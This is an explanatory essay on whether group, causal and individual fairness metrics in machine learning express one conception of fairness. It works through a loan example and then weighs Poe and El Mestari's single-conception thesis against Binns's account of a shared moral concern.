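# Do group, causal and individual fairness in machine learning share one conception of fairness?

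## The three families of fairness metrics

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how to detect and limit discrimination by predictive models. A predictive model is a program that has learned from records of past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will commit another offence. The output is usually a score, which the model's user turns into a decision by picking a threshold. A bank, for example, lends to applicants who score above the threshold and refuses those who score below it. People worry that such decisions go worse for people of a certain race, sex, age or religion. Characteristics like these, which define the groups between which people fear unfairness, are called *sensitive attributes*.

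Over the past fifteen years, researchers have proposed many *fairness metrics*, formulas for judging whether, or how far, a model's decisions are fair. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 notions of fairness, with a metric for each. Surveys commonly sort them into three families: group, causal and individual fairness. Recent work such as *CAFP* (2026), which proposes a way to correct a finished model's predictions, still starts from that division. Researchers give the families unequal attention. Of the 95 papers on fair software in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), 56 deal with group fairness, 36 with individual fairness and only two with causal fairness.

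The three families of metrics might express three *conceptions of fairness*, or substantive views of what fairness requires, or they might be three techniques for applying a single conception. Robert Lee Poe and Soumia Zohra El Mestari call the three-way split misleading in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They claim that all the metrics express one conception, similarity of outcomes across sensitive groups. This claim is the *single-conception thesis*, and judging it requires knowing the metrics' formulas.

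### Why researchers wanted formulas

Hiding the sensitive attribute from a model, known as fairness through unawareness, is a poor remedy for discrimination because other features carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features redundant encodings. Where housing is segregated, for instance, a model that is not given an applicant's race can recover much of that information from the address. Checking for discrimination therefore requires examining the decisions themselves, using some measure of fairness.

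COMPAS, a program by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, set off a public dispute over which fairness measure to use. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. According to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), ProPublica's reporters found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was correct equally often for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were at least approximately true. The two sides had used different measures, and each treated its own as the test of bias. Chouldechova also warns that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical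 one".

### A population of borrowers

A small invented example shows how the metrics differ. A hundred people from group A and a hundred from group B apply to a bank for the same loan. In group A, 60 applicants would repay the loan, and in group B, 30 would. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the property one wants to predict, so the base rates here are 60% and 30%.

These numbers don't show why the base rates differ. Group B may be younger, past discrimination may have left it poorer, or the bank may have made default more likely by charging it higher interest. A real bank also couldn't have all these numbers, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

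The sensitive attribute S is either A or B. X is everything else the bank knows about an applicant. Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the bank lends and 0 if it refuses. P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is the share of group A that gets a loan.

### Group fairness

Group metrics compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), four of them remain the most widely used.

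*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity or independence, requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).

This means the bank lends to the same share of each group. An auditor checks this by counting the loans made to each group of a hundred, without considering who would have repaid. In practice, the auditor reports the difference or ratio between the two lending rates and allows some tolerance.

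Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect forecast of repayment whenever base rates differ. They proposed *equalized odds*, also known as separation, which requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The auditor now has to split each group by whether people would repay. Of the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would repay, the same share of each group must get the loan (equal true positive rates). The share must also be equal across groups for the 40 in A and the 70 in B who would not repay (equal false positive rates). A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition for people who would repay (y = 1). The rationale is that these people should have an equal chance of getting a loan, whichever group they belong to.

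*Predictive parity* turns the condition round:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = B).

To test for predictive parity, the auditor looks at the people who got a loan and checks whether the same share of borrowers in each group repays. Northpointe relied on this measure. The corresponding condition for scores is *calibration*, which requires applicants with the same score to repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Both conditions belong to the family called sufficiency. Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be spread differently in the two groups.

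Equalized odds and predictive parity both compare predictions with actual outcomes, but equalized odds conditions on the outcome and predictive parity on the prediction. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, describe this as a difference of standpoint. An applicant who would repay wants to know her chance of getting the loan, while the bank wants to know how many of the people it has lent to will repay.

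An auditor can compute all four metrics from a table with three columns, for group, decision and actual repayment, and demographic parity doesn't need the repayment column. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics "oblivious" because they don't depend on the applicants' other features or the inner workings of the model. This makes them easy to check, even on a model that its owner keeps secret. But two quite different processes will both pass or both fail if they produce the same table.

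### Individual fairness

Individual fairness starts from the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its standard form. One case they had in mind was an advertising network that sorted visitors to websites into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. Their condition is

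D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of individuals x and y.

The right-hand side is the *similarity metric* d, a distance function that measures how much two people differ for the purposes of the task. It is close to zero for people who are nearly interchangeable as borrowers and close to one for people who have little in common. On the left, M is the decision procedure, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D is the distance between two people's probabilities. With only two outcomes, loan or no loan, D can be the difference between their chances of a loan. If x has an 80% chance and d(x, y) = 0.1, then y must have a chance between 70% and 90%. The inequality is a Lipschitz condition, which means it limits how much the outcome probabilities can differ relative to how much the people differ. Later authors often multiply the right-hand side by a constant L to loosen or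 tighten the requirement.

The condition more or less requires lending decisions to use probabilities. A bank with a hard threshold gives an applicant just above it a 100% chance of approval and an applicant just below it a 0% chance, even though the two may be almost identical.

Many procedures can satisfy the formula under the same d. One lender may aim a product at people with poor credit and another at people with good credit, and both may treat similar people alike. Even a bank that gave everyone the same 50% chance of a loan would satisfy the formula for any d. Dwork and colleagues therefore combine the condition with a measure of the decision maker's losses and look for the fair procedure that minimizes those losses.

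Most of the moral content therefore comes from the choice of the distance d, which the mathematics does not supply. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to typically set or propose it. Castelnovo and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think defining a distance on ethical grounds is almost as hard as defining fairness itself.

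This requires a very different audit of the two hundred borrowers. The auditor has to compare the applicants in pairs, 19,900 in all, and check how similar the two people in each pair are as borrowers and how differently the bank has treated them. The base rates of 60% and 30% and the number of loans in each group don't help. S does not appear in the formula and can enter only through d, if whoever defines d decides that membership of A or B should, or should not, count towards similarity.

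### Causal fairness

Causal metrics concern how the sensitive attribute influenced the decision. The best known is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). On this view, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

Saying what would have been the same requires a model of causes. The usual tool is a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable, an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, and no loops. The model also includes *latent variables*, usually written U, for factors that nobody recorded, such as thrift or luck. Equations state how each variable results from the variables that point to it and its own latent factor. An *intervention*, which a randomised experiment carries out physically, replaces one of these equations with a fixed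 value. This removes the arrows into the variable but keeps those out of it, so the variable still affects others.

A toy model shows how this works. Suppose that membership of group A raises a person's income X by 10 (in thousands), and that the rest comes from a latent factor U. For a member of A, then, X = U + 10, and for a member of B, X = U. The bank lends to anyone with an income of at least 35. An applicant from group B earns 30, and the bank refuses her. Would it have refused her had she belonged to A? The calculation has three steps:

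1. Abduction: infer the latent factor from what one has observed. She is in B and earns 30, so her U is 30.
2. Action: intervene on the sensitive attribute and set it to A.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with her own U. Her income is now 40, and the bank lends.

The two decisions differ, so the bank's rule is not counterfactually fair. In real applications the evidence rarely fixes U exactly, and the answers are probabilities. The general condition, for a person in group B with features x, is

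P(Ŷ with S set to A = 1 | X = x, S = B) = P(Ŷ with S set to B = 1 | X = x, S = B),

and likewise for a person in group A.

The counterfactual applicant differs from the real one in everything that her group membership has caused, not just in the entry for "group" on the application form. Had the auditor changed only that entry, the applicant's income would have stayed at 30, the bank would have refused her both times, and its rule would have looked fair. A bank that could somehow decide on U alone would pass, because group membership does not affect U. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly.

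"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that uses colour alone overcharges them, although it never looks at race. In a simple linear model, the insurer can correct this by including race in the calculation, which lets it separate out the part of the colour preference that comes from aggression.

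Some influences of the sensitive attribute may be acceptable. An employer might think it legitimate to consider an applicant's type of degree, even if men and women tend to choose different degrees. Path-specific counterfactual fairness allows for this. We change the applicant's sex, hold the degree fixed, let all the other consequences follow, and compare the decisions. Someone has to decide which causal paths are acceptable, much as someone has to define the similarity metric d for individual fairness.

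Causal fairness metrics depend on assumptions that we cannot fully check against data. Castelnovo and colleagues note that infinitely many counterfactual models fit the same causal graph, and that we generally cannot tell from observation which is right, because the models describe things that did not happen. For the two hundred borrowers, the counts of 60 and 30 show only the outcomes. The auditor would also need to know how belonging to group B affects income, credit rating and whatever else the bank looks at, and then work out what would have happened to each applicant had they belonged to the other group.

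### Where the three-way split comes from

Castelnovo and colleagues derive the three families from two separate distinctions, not as three answers to one question. The first separates observational criteria, which need only the recorded data and decisions, from causal criteria, which also need a model of how the data came about. The second separates criteria that compare groups from criteria that compare individuals, so combining the two gives four categories. The counts in the table come from Islam and colleagues, who sorted their 34 notions along much the same lines.

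| | Compares groups | Compares individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 15 notions, e.g. demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity | 4 notions, e.g. the Lipschitz condition |
| Causal | 12 notions, e.g. equal loan rates if everyone were first placed in A and then in B | 3 notions, e.g. counterfactual fairness |

The three-family scheme splits the upper row in two and leaves the lower row whole. The families are defined by different criteria, so a metric can belong to two of them. Counterfactual fairness, for example, is both causal and individual. It is the best-known causal notion but not a typical one, because 12 of the 15 causal notions compare groups.

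Surveys classify counterfactual fairness differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) places it under causal fairness, while *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) labels it individual. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) also label it individual in *EARN Fairness*, which has group, subgroup and individual categories but no causal one. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) use the three usual families in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, but they describe counterfactual fairness under individual fairness and its path-specific variant under causal fairness. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) list counterfactual fairness twice, once for the type of relation it involves and once for its scope, which is probably the most accurate approach.

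Some papers classify counterfactual fairness in stranger ways. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists it as a group metric called "causation", alongside independence, separation and sufficiency. This is hard to reconcile with Kusner and colleagues' explicit description of their definition as individual-level. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives it a category of its own, but explains it with a loan applicant whose race or gender changes while all other attributes stay constant. This example again changes only an entry on the application form and omits the causal consequences that set counterfactual fairness apart.

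Even the word "individual" changes meaning between the rows of the table. The upper row compares two real people who resemble each other, while the lower row compares one person with the same person as she would have been in the other group. Castelnovo and colleagues explicitly call these two different concepts of individual fairness. A bank can satisfy one and violate the other. In the toy model, a bank that based its decisions on U would treat an applicant from A with an income of 40 exactly like an applicant from B with an income of 30, but it would have to treat two applicants who both earn 36, one from each group, as different cases.

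The line between group and individual metrics is not sharp either. Conditional demographic parity requires demographic parity only among applicants who are alike in some respect, such as credit rating, so that a man and a woman with equal ratings have equal chances. If applicants must also match on income, then profession, then everything else the bank knows, the comparison of large groups gradually becomes a comparison of people who are alike in all respects except the sensitive attribute.

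Both distinctions concern the form of a metric, meaning what information it requires and whom it compares, and not its purpose. The existence of three families is therefore not evidence of three conceptions of fairness, nor is their untidiness evidence that there is only one.

### What would make two metrics express the same conception

Part of the dispute comes from the fact that "the same conception" can mean at least three things.

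Two metrics can be said to share a conception of fairness if they pass and fail the same models. On a strict reading, they must do so in every possible population, which makes even demographic parity and equalized odds different conceptions. On a looser reading, they need only mostly agree on real data. Islam and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that many metrics correlate strongly and are to that extent redundant. But such agreement may depend on the particular population. If two groups have equal base rates, a perfect forecast of repayment satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, but this doesn't show that the three formulas mean the same thing. Dwork and colleagues found a similar dependence for individual fairness, since their condition guarantees demographic parity between two groups only if the groups are already close to each other as measured by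 d.

Sharing one conception of fairness can also mean having the *same justification*, so that the reasons for caring about one metric are also the reasons for caring about the other. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) applies something like this test within the group family. It finds that group metrics differ in how they measure the benefit or harm of a decision, and in which people are assumed to have a moral claim to the benefit. The test is demanding, perhaps too demanding, because a single formula can have different justifications and so count as more than one conception. Castelnovo and colleagues give several reasons for using demographic parity, including a wish to bring about equality between groups regardless of what the data show, and distrust of the data, for instance where the record of "good" applicants consists of the past decisions of prejudiced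 loan officers. Somebody moved only by distrust of the data would drop demographic parity once trustworthy records became available, while somebody moved by the wish for equality would keep it.

In the remaining sense, the metrics have the *same goal*, meaning that they are different means of bringing about one state of affairs. Tang and colleagues allow for this by separating the mission, which is the kind of fairness one wants to enforce, from the means of pursuing it. Two metrics can share a goal and still give different results, as two medical tests for one disease do when one is cruder. The single-conception thesis is that the three families share a goal, so examples in which they give different results for the same model do not by themselves refute it.

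Goals can, however, be described as broadly as one likes. Every metric in the table serves the goal of less discrimination, which is true but uninformative. Poe and El Mestari's candidate, similar outcomes across sensitive groups, is specific enough that it could be wrong. Suppose a model satisfies some metric but approves loans for two groups at very different rates. If the metric's defenders regard this as a failure, that is evidence that they wanted similar outcomes. If they regard the result as fair, they must have had a different goal.

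## The argument that all three families seek similar group outcomes

Robert Lee Poe, of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, and Soumia Zohra El Mestari, of the University of Luxembourg, posted *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* in June 2023. Most of the paper argues that making outcomes similar reduces accuracy wherever groups really differ. It begins with the thesis that every fairness metric serves similar group outcomes because, if that is true, the loss of accuracy is a problem for fair machine learning as a whole, not just for people who use demographic parity.

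Poe and El Mestari argue in continuous prose, but the steps are roughly these:

1. A metric expresses a conception of fairness only if it settles which outcomes are fair.
2. Group metrics settle this by limiting how far the outcomes of different groups may differ.
3. Causal metrics serve the same aim with other techniques.
4. Individual fairness requires consistency, and consistency alone doesn't settle which outcomes are fair.
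5. There are no other families, so the metrics contain only one conception: similarity of outcomes across groups.

They never state the opening step, but their treatment of individual fairness depends on it.

### Group and causal metrics

Poe and El Mestari argue that group fairness metrics secure similar outcomes for groups, which may require treating the groups unequally. They therefore call the usual slogan, that groups deserve equal treatment, misleading. A bank that applies one credit threshold to everybody treats groups A and B alike in an obvious sense, but it may lend to them at very different rates. To bring the rates closer together, the bank has to alter the training data, constrain the model during training, or adjust the finished decisions. It must first choose a metric, which sets how much difference between the groups is acceptable. On this view, independence, separation and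 sufficiency are different ways of setting this limit, and the large number of group metrics is not evidence of rival ideals.

Perhaps the best evidence for this step is how researchers use the word "bias". In statistics, bias is a deviation from the true value of a quantity. In fair machine learning, it commonly means a deviation from similarity between groups, as Poe and El Mestari point out, citing several surveys. A correct estimate can then count as biased simply because it differs between groups, as we would expect if similarity were the goal.

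The 2023 paper gives causal fairness a single sentence and four citations. A revised version of the argument, Poe and El Mestari (2024), in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, adds an example. It sets demographic parity beside a causal counterpart:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = A)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = B)).

Here do(S = A) stands for an intervention that places everyone in group A. Both formulas require two rates of favourable decisions to match, and they differ only in whether the rates come from the recorded groups or from a causal model.

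The argument is persuasive for this metric, but the metric is among the causal ones closest to demographic parity. Poe and El Mestari also cite Kusner and colleagues' paper on counterfactual fairness for their claim. Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a counterfactual version of herself, not one group with another. Showing that the claim holds there too would take a separate argument, which neither version of Poe and El Mestari's paper gives.

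### Individual fairness as an empty rule

Poe and El Mestari give individual fairness the most attention because researchers often present it as the alternative to group fairness. They accept that consistency may be necessary for fairness but deny that it amounts to a conception of fairness. They call individual fairness circular as a definition, because choosing the distance d requires already having some idea of what is fair.

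The two hundred borrowers show how much group outcomes depend on the distance. Suppose one bank measures how alike two applicants are by their chances of repaying, and another by their rank within their own group, so that the tenth-best applicant in A counts as identical to the tenth-best in B. The bank that uses ranks has to give equally ranked applicants the same chance of a loan, and because each group has a hundred members, its expected lending rates in A and B are equal. The bank that uses chances of repayment can lend to A far more often than to B. Both banks treat similar people similarly, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either.

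In 2024 Poe and El Mestari sharpened this point by asking what "similar" could mean in Aristotle's maxim that similar people should receive similar treatment. If it means similar in every respect, the maxim applies to nobody, because any two people differ somehow. If it means similar in at least one respect, the maxim applies to everybody and requires the same treatment for all. The remaining option is similarity in a morally significant respect, but then another rule has to specify that respect. The maxim adds only the tautology that people who fall under that rule should get what it prescribes.

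They do see a use for consistency as a check on data quality, though not on fairness. If two nearly identical applicants have opposite repayment records, somebody may have entered one record wrongly, or the bank may have failed to collect a feature that would explain the difference.

So someone has to supply the distance. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* describes three proposals from the literature: experts in the field could define it, an algorithm could learn it, or group metrics could fill the gap. Only the last leads directly back to similar group outcomes. The other two leave the goal open, which seems to me the argument's weakest point logically.

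An empty rule is compatible with any conception of fairness, and a bank that measures distance by the chance of repayment has given the rule a conception close to merit. Poe and El Mestari can reply that the merit lies in the distance and not in the fairness metric, since they limit their claim to what metrics "technically" define. The reply works, but it narrows their thesis to a claim about formulas, which no longer covers what people who use individual fairness want from it.

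### Similarity that benefits the underprivileged

The 2023 paper adds a condition, because similar outcomes can help or hurt an underprivileged group, depending on the decision. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of B and 40% of A, and the relevant legal or moral code identifies B as underprivileged. Equalizing the rates would remove B's advantage. According to Poe and El Mestari, researchers don't want that. They say that the choice of metric, and whether to use one at all, must depend on context, so that similar outcomes are sought only when they favour underprivileged groups. Fairness in this literature therefore means similar outcomes when they benefit the underprivileged at the expense of the privileged, which Poe and El Mestari call equity.

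Most of the formulas don't contain this clause. Demographic parity fails by the same amount whichever group is ahead, so the evidence has to come from how researchers recommend using it. The disparate impact metric is an exception. In the form that Poe and El Mestari give in 2024, with the common 80% threshold, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) ≥ 0.8.

If B is the underprivileged group, a bank that lends to 50% of A must lend to at least 40% of B, but it could lend to 90% of B and still pass the disparate impact test. Poe and El Mestari don't mention that the test is one-sided, although this helps their case. They report that disparate impact is the most common metric in commercial systems for pre-selecting job applicants.

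They find three justifications for the clause, and some researchers combine them. The first is legal and draws on American and European doctrines against neutral rules that disadvantage one group more than others, and on affirmative action and its European counterpart, positive action. The second comes from critical race and gender studies, where scholars treat a disparity that disfavours an underprivileged group as discrimination in itself. The third is a moral argument for distributing goods by equity instead of merit.

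These reasons can support different judgments about the same disparity. Under EU law, a hiring criterion that disadvantages one group is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Someone who cares about fairness for legal reasons could therefore accept a disparity that someone who equates disparity with discrimination would reject. If sharing a conception meant sharing a justification, Poe and El Mestari's own account would give the field several conceptions, so their thesis has to be about a shared goal.

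### Why they think it matters

Poe and El Mestari worry about how policymakers will understand the word "fair". They write that governments rely heavily on this research field for solutions, and a White House document, the AI Bill of Rights, already asks for equitable automated decisions. Yet people outside the field disagree about how to distribute scarce goods, and many think merit should decide.

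If the bank could forecast repayment perfectly, it could lend to exactly the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would repay. Somebody who believes in merit could call this fair, since every applicant who would repay gets a loan and nobody else does. A regulator who recognises only similar outcomes as fairness would call the model unfair, when it may satisfy a different view of fairness. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* warns that policymakers may come to think no automated decision can be fair without an equity-based correction.

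Poe and El Mestari also suggest why the field might have ended up with one conception. An accurate model can already satisfy a merit-based view, so there was little need to invent a metric for it. Where groups differ, an accurate model cannot satisfy the equity-based view, so researchers who wanted equity had to build new tools. Poe and El Mestari make clear that this is a guess, but it is plausible. If they are right, the list of metrics is a poor guide to what researchers believe about fairness, because it includes only the views that needed new mathematics.

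Poe and El Mestari write that they have "neither advocated for nor disparaged any particular conception", and that they hope for a wider range of conceptions. Their language is not always neutral. For example, they describe removing group differences as altering data "to reflect a false world". Still, their thesis concerns what the metrics have in common, so a supporter of equity could consistently accept it.

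### Three readings of the thesis

"Group similarity in outcomes" is ambiguous, because "outcome" may refer only to the decision or may also cover the model's errors, such as the share of good borrowers whom the bank turns away. Together with the clause about underprivileged groups, this gives three readings of the thesis:

- **Weak:** every fairness metric compares some statistic across groups.
- **Middle:** every fairness metric serves to make rates of favourable decisions similar across groups.
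- **Strong:** every fairness metric serves to make those rates similar in order to benefit underprivileged groups.

The weak reading concerns the form of the metrics, so we can check it against their formulas. It is true of group metrics almost by definition, but false of the Lipschitz condition as written, which mentions no groups. Even if it were true of every metric, we would learn little from it, because two metrics can compare different statistics for different purposes.

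The rest of the 2023 paper depends on the middle reading. For example, Poe and El Mestari say that if the real differences in a population produce a demographic parity of 0.4, then 0.4 is the limit of fairness for any model that reflects that population. This treats demographic parity as the measure of fairness. But when they explain how separation and sufficiency fit the thesis, they say only that these define acceptable dissimilarity in their own ways, which supports only the weak reading. In the 2024 version, which is more careful, they use the phrase "group similarity in outcomes" specifically for the independence metrics and aim their criticism at those, though they still call group fairness the only substantive approach.

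*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) separates definitions of fairness that limit the effects of decisions on disparities from those that limit the effects of legally protected characteristics, such as race, on decisions. Anyone who argues that all three families seek similar group outcomes would have to show that people want to limit the influence of race on a decision because they want similar rates across groups.

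Poe and El Mestari (2023) state the strong reading. If researchers also wanted to equalize rates in cases where the underprivileged group is ahead, the strong reading would be false, but the middle reading would still hold.

### The experiment

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* ends with an experiment, which Poe and El Mestari offer as a proof of concept for studying the trade-off with accuracy. They generated three artificial datasets, D1, D2 and D3. Each record has a group (1 or 0), a number V for the non-sensitive information, and a favourable or unfavourable outcome. They then applied methods that repair a dataset before a model is trained on it, and compared *group skew* before and after. Group skew is the variation in V between the groups divided by the variation within them, so it rises as the groups' averages move apart.

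| Dataset | Favourable outcomes, group 1 / group 0 | Skew before repair | After full disparate impact removal | After reweighing | After FairBalance | After statistical disparity removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 70% / 50% | 2356.41 | 2.30 | 369.52 | 167.19 | 693.32 |
| D2 | 80% / 20% | 2332.88 | 3.51 | 325.51 | 144.88 | 693.32 |
| D3 | 50% / 50% | 2790.86 | 4.73 | 2720.71 | 2717.75 | 1020.47 |

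The disparate impact remover shifts the two groups' values of V towards each other until they overlap completely. Poe and El Mestari also ran it at partial strength, and the skew of D1 fell to 1268.29 at a setting of 0.3 and to 710.91 at 0.5. They used reweighing and FairBalance to pursue equalized odds, and the statistical disparity remover to pursue demographic parity. A variant of FairBalance gave the same figures as the original version. Poe and El Mestari conclude that the repaired data describe a different world from the original data, and that a model trained and tested on the repaired data may do badly in the real world, assuming that the original sample was representative.

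The experiment is weak evidence for the single-conception thesis. Its three metrics (disparate impact, equalized odds and statistical parity) are all group metrics, so the results don't bear on causal or individual fairness. The evidence for the trade-off is also indirect, because Poe and El Mestari infer the loss of accuracy from how much the repairs changed the data and don't report any model's accuracy before or after the repairs.

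D3 poses a more basic problem. Half of each group has a favourable outcome, so there is nothing to correct by the standard of similar outcomes. Yet D3 has the highest skew of the three datasets, because group skew measures V, not outcomes. In all three, V averages 5.5 in group 1 and 6 in group 0, even though group 0 does worse than group 1 in D1 and D2 and equally well in D3. Full disparate impact removal cuts the skew of D3 from 2790.86 to 4.73, although there was no gap in outcomes to close.

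The skew figures are also hard to reproduce. The printed formula leaves out the squares that a variance requires, and without them both sums come to zero. With the squares restored, the averages and spreads in the paper give ratios of about 0.24 for D1, 0.31 for D2 and 0.28 for D3. The published figures are in the thousands and rank the datasets differently, so they must involve a further step the paper doesn't describe.

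### Publication and replies

On 31 May 2023, Poe and El Mestari submitted *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* to a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on the unfairness of AI. It does not seem to have appeared there. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as a preprint, and the special issue's editorial, *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the (Un)fairness of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not name it among the contributions. In the editorial, Starke, Blanke and colleagues sort definitions of fairness into statistical, similarity-based and causal ones, and take their variety to reflect "diverse perspectives on what fairness entails".

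The 2024 version, published at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, includes the argument about the three families. Most of that paper is about the legal consequences, which Poe (2023) had already turned to in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*. The 2024 version omits the experiment, the clause about underprivileged groups and the statement of neutrality, so only the preprint supports the strong reading.

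Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. The closest is *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024), from the same conference, which disputes the idea that fairness corrections always amount to positive action. It doesn't cite Poe or El Mestari, but one of its examples bears on the thesis. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients who a model predicts will have high healthcare costs. If discrimination has kept some group from treatment, its past costs will understate its needs. Predicting need directly would bring that group more care and might narrow the gap between groups, but the reason for doing it is that the old model misjudged how ill people were. Somebody could want this correction without aiming for similar group outcomes.

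Poe and El Mestari could reply that the hospital has only improved its model, because they treat repairing inaccurate data and models as ordinary machine learning. In their view, fair machine learning begins only where accurate predictions still leave a gap. But this makes the thesis true partly by definition. If work that aims at accuracy never counts as fair machine learning, even when the researchers doing it care about discrimination, similar outcomes will seem to be the field's only remaining goal.

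## The view that the families share a moral concern but not a target

The families could share a moral concern without all aiming at similar outcomes. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Reuben Binns argues that individual and group metrics can express the same concern, and that they seem to conflict mainly because people leave their assumptions unstated. Poe and El Mestari cite Binns on the link between individual fairness and Aristotle, but he differs from them in holding that the shared concern requires similar outcomes across groups only in some situations.

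Binns starts with an employer who uses a model to choose job applicants for interview. The model favours men, so the employer corrects it. A man who then gets no interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. The employer seems to have to choose between fairness to women as a group and fairness to this man as an individual.

### Consistency and egalitarianism

Binns argues that consistency and egalitarianism can each support either individual or group fairness. This counts against an obvious explanation of the conflict between the two families, which is that individual fairness rests on consistency and group fairness on egalitarianism.

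In law, consistency means that judges who face identical cases should reach the same verdict. An ordinary trained model meets this standard automatically, because it always gives the same output for the same inputs, even after someone corrects it for group fairness. The rejected man can call himself similar to the successful women only if he leaves gender out of the comparison, and consistency alone does not determine what to leave out.

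Binns mostly relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that people may end up worse off through their own choices but not through bad luck. Nobody chooses their race or sex, so a luck egalitarian has an obvious reason to compare groups. The same principle can also shape the similarity metric used in individual fairness. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one took the exam in her second language. Whoever defines the metric could rate her as better qualified, because her score probably took more ability or effort. This applies luck egalitarianism to individuals without comparing group rates. However, egalitarians disagree about what counts as luck, and those who count natural talent as luck would need a different metric.

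### Individual justice

Some people may prefer individual fairness because it seems to treat people as individuals. The idea behind this, which Binns calls *individual justice*, is that each person deserves to be assessed on her own qualities and circumstances, without generalisations from other people's cases. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the particular case), and it is one reason for having a human official review automated decisions.

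An individually fair model does not provide this. Like any other model, it is trained on past cases and gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features. If a bank records only income, debts and repayment history, two borrowers who match on all three get the same prediction, even if one is about to start a better job. Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of group generalisation, in which each group consists of people with the same recorded features.

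This is a good description of how the models predict, but it does not make individual fairness a version of demographic parity. People who share a point in the feature space are not a sensitive group, and the Lipschitz condition does not require equal rates at distant points. The argument removes one reason for preferring individual fairness to group fairness, but it does not show that the two have the same goal.

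### The admissions example

Binns's main example is a college that considers applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. One group has lower average scores and graduates less often. Binns thinks the college should decide why this is so before it chooses a metric.

Suppose the college decides that the difference in scores is mostly due to structural discrimination, so that members of the lower-scoring group had to overcome more to reach any given score and will face more obstacles at college. It could then require demographic parity, or it could use individual fairness with an adjusted similarity metric. If adversity costs the group 100 points on average, an applicant from this group with a score of 1500 counts as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested such an adjustment. Under either approach, an applicant from the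 better-off group with 1550 might lose a place to someone with 1500 and complain, so individual fairness can lead to the same complaint it was meant to prevent.

Now suppose the college decides that the difference comes from personal choice, perhaps because one group studies harder. It can compare applicants by their raw scores. If it prefers a group metric, it can use calibration, which allows different predictions for the two groups as long as the predictions match each group's actual graduation rate.

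| Why the groups differ | Individual metric | Group metric |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity by raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity by adjusted scores | Demographic parity |

Both rows reflect the same concern, that people should not lose out because of circumstances beyond their control. But if the college attributes the disparity to choice, this concern gives it no reason to equalize admission rates. This is the main difference from the single-conception thesis.

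Even adjusted scores lead to equal admission rates only if the adjustment covers the whole gap between the groups. Suppose four applicants from the disadvantaged group score 1100, 1200, 1300 and 1400, four from the other group score 1200, 1300, 1400 and 1500, and the college admits everyone with at least 1400. By raw scores, it admits one applicant from the disadvantaged group and two from the other. If it adds 100 points to the disadvantaged group's scores, it admits two from each. But if that group had scored 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300, the college would admit only one of its members after the same adjustment. A college that attributed 100 points of this 200-point gap to adversity would consider the unequal result fair.

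Binns also mentions the possibility that members of an under-represented group are better qualified than everyone else once one allows for bias. The same concern would then be a reason to admit them at a higher rate than the other group.

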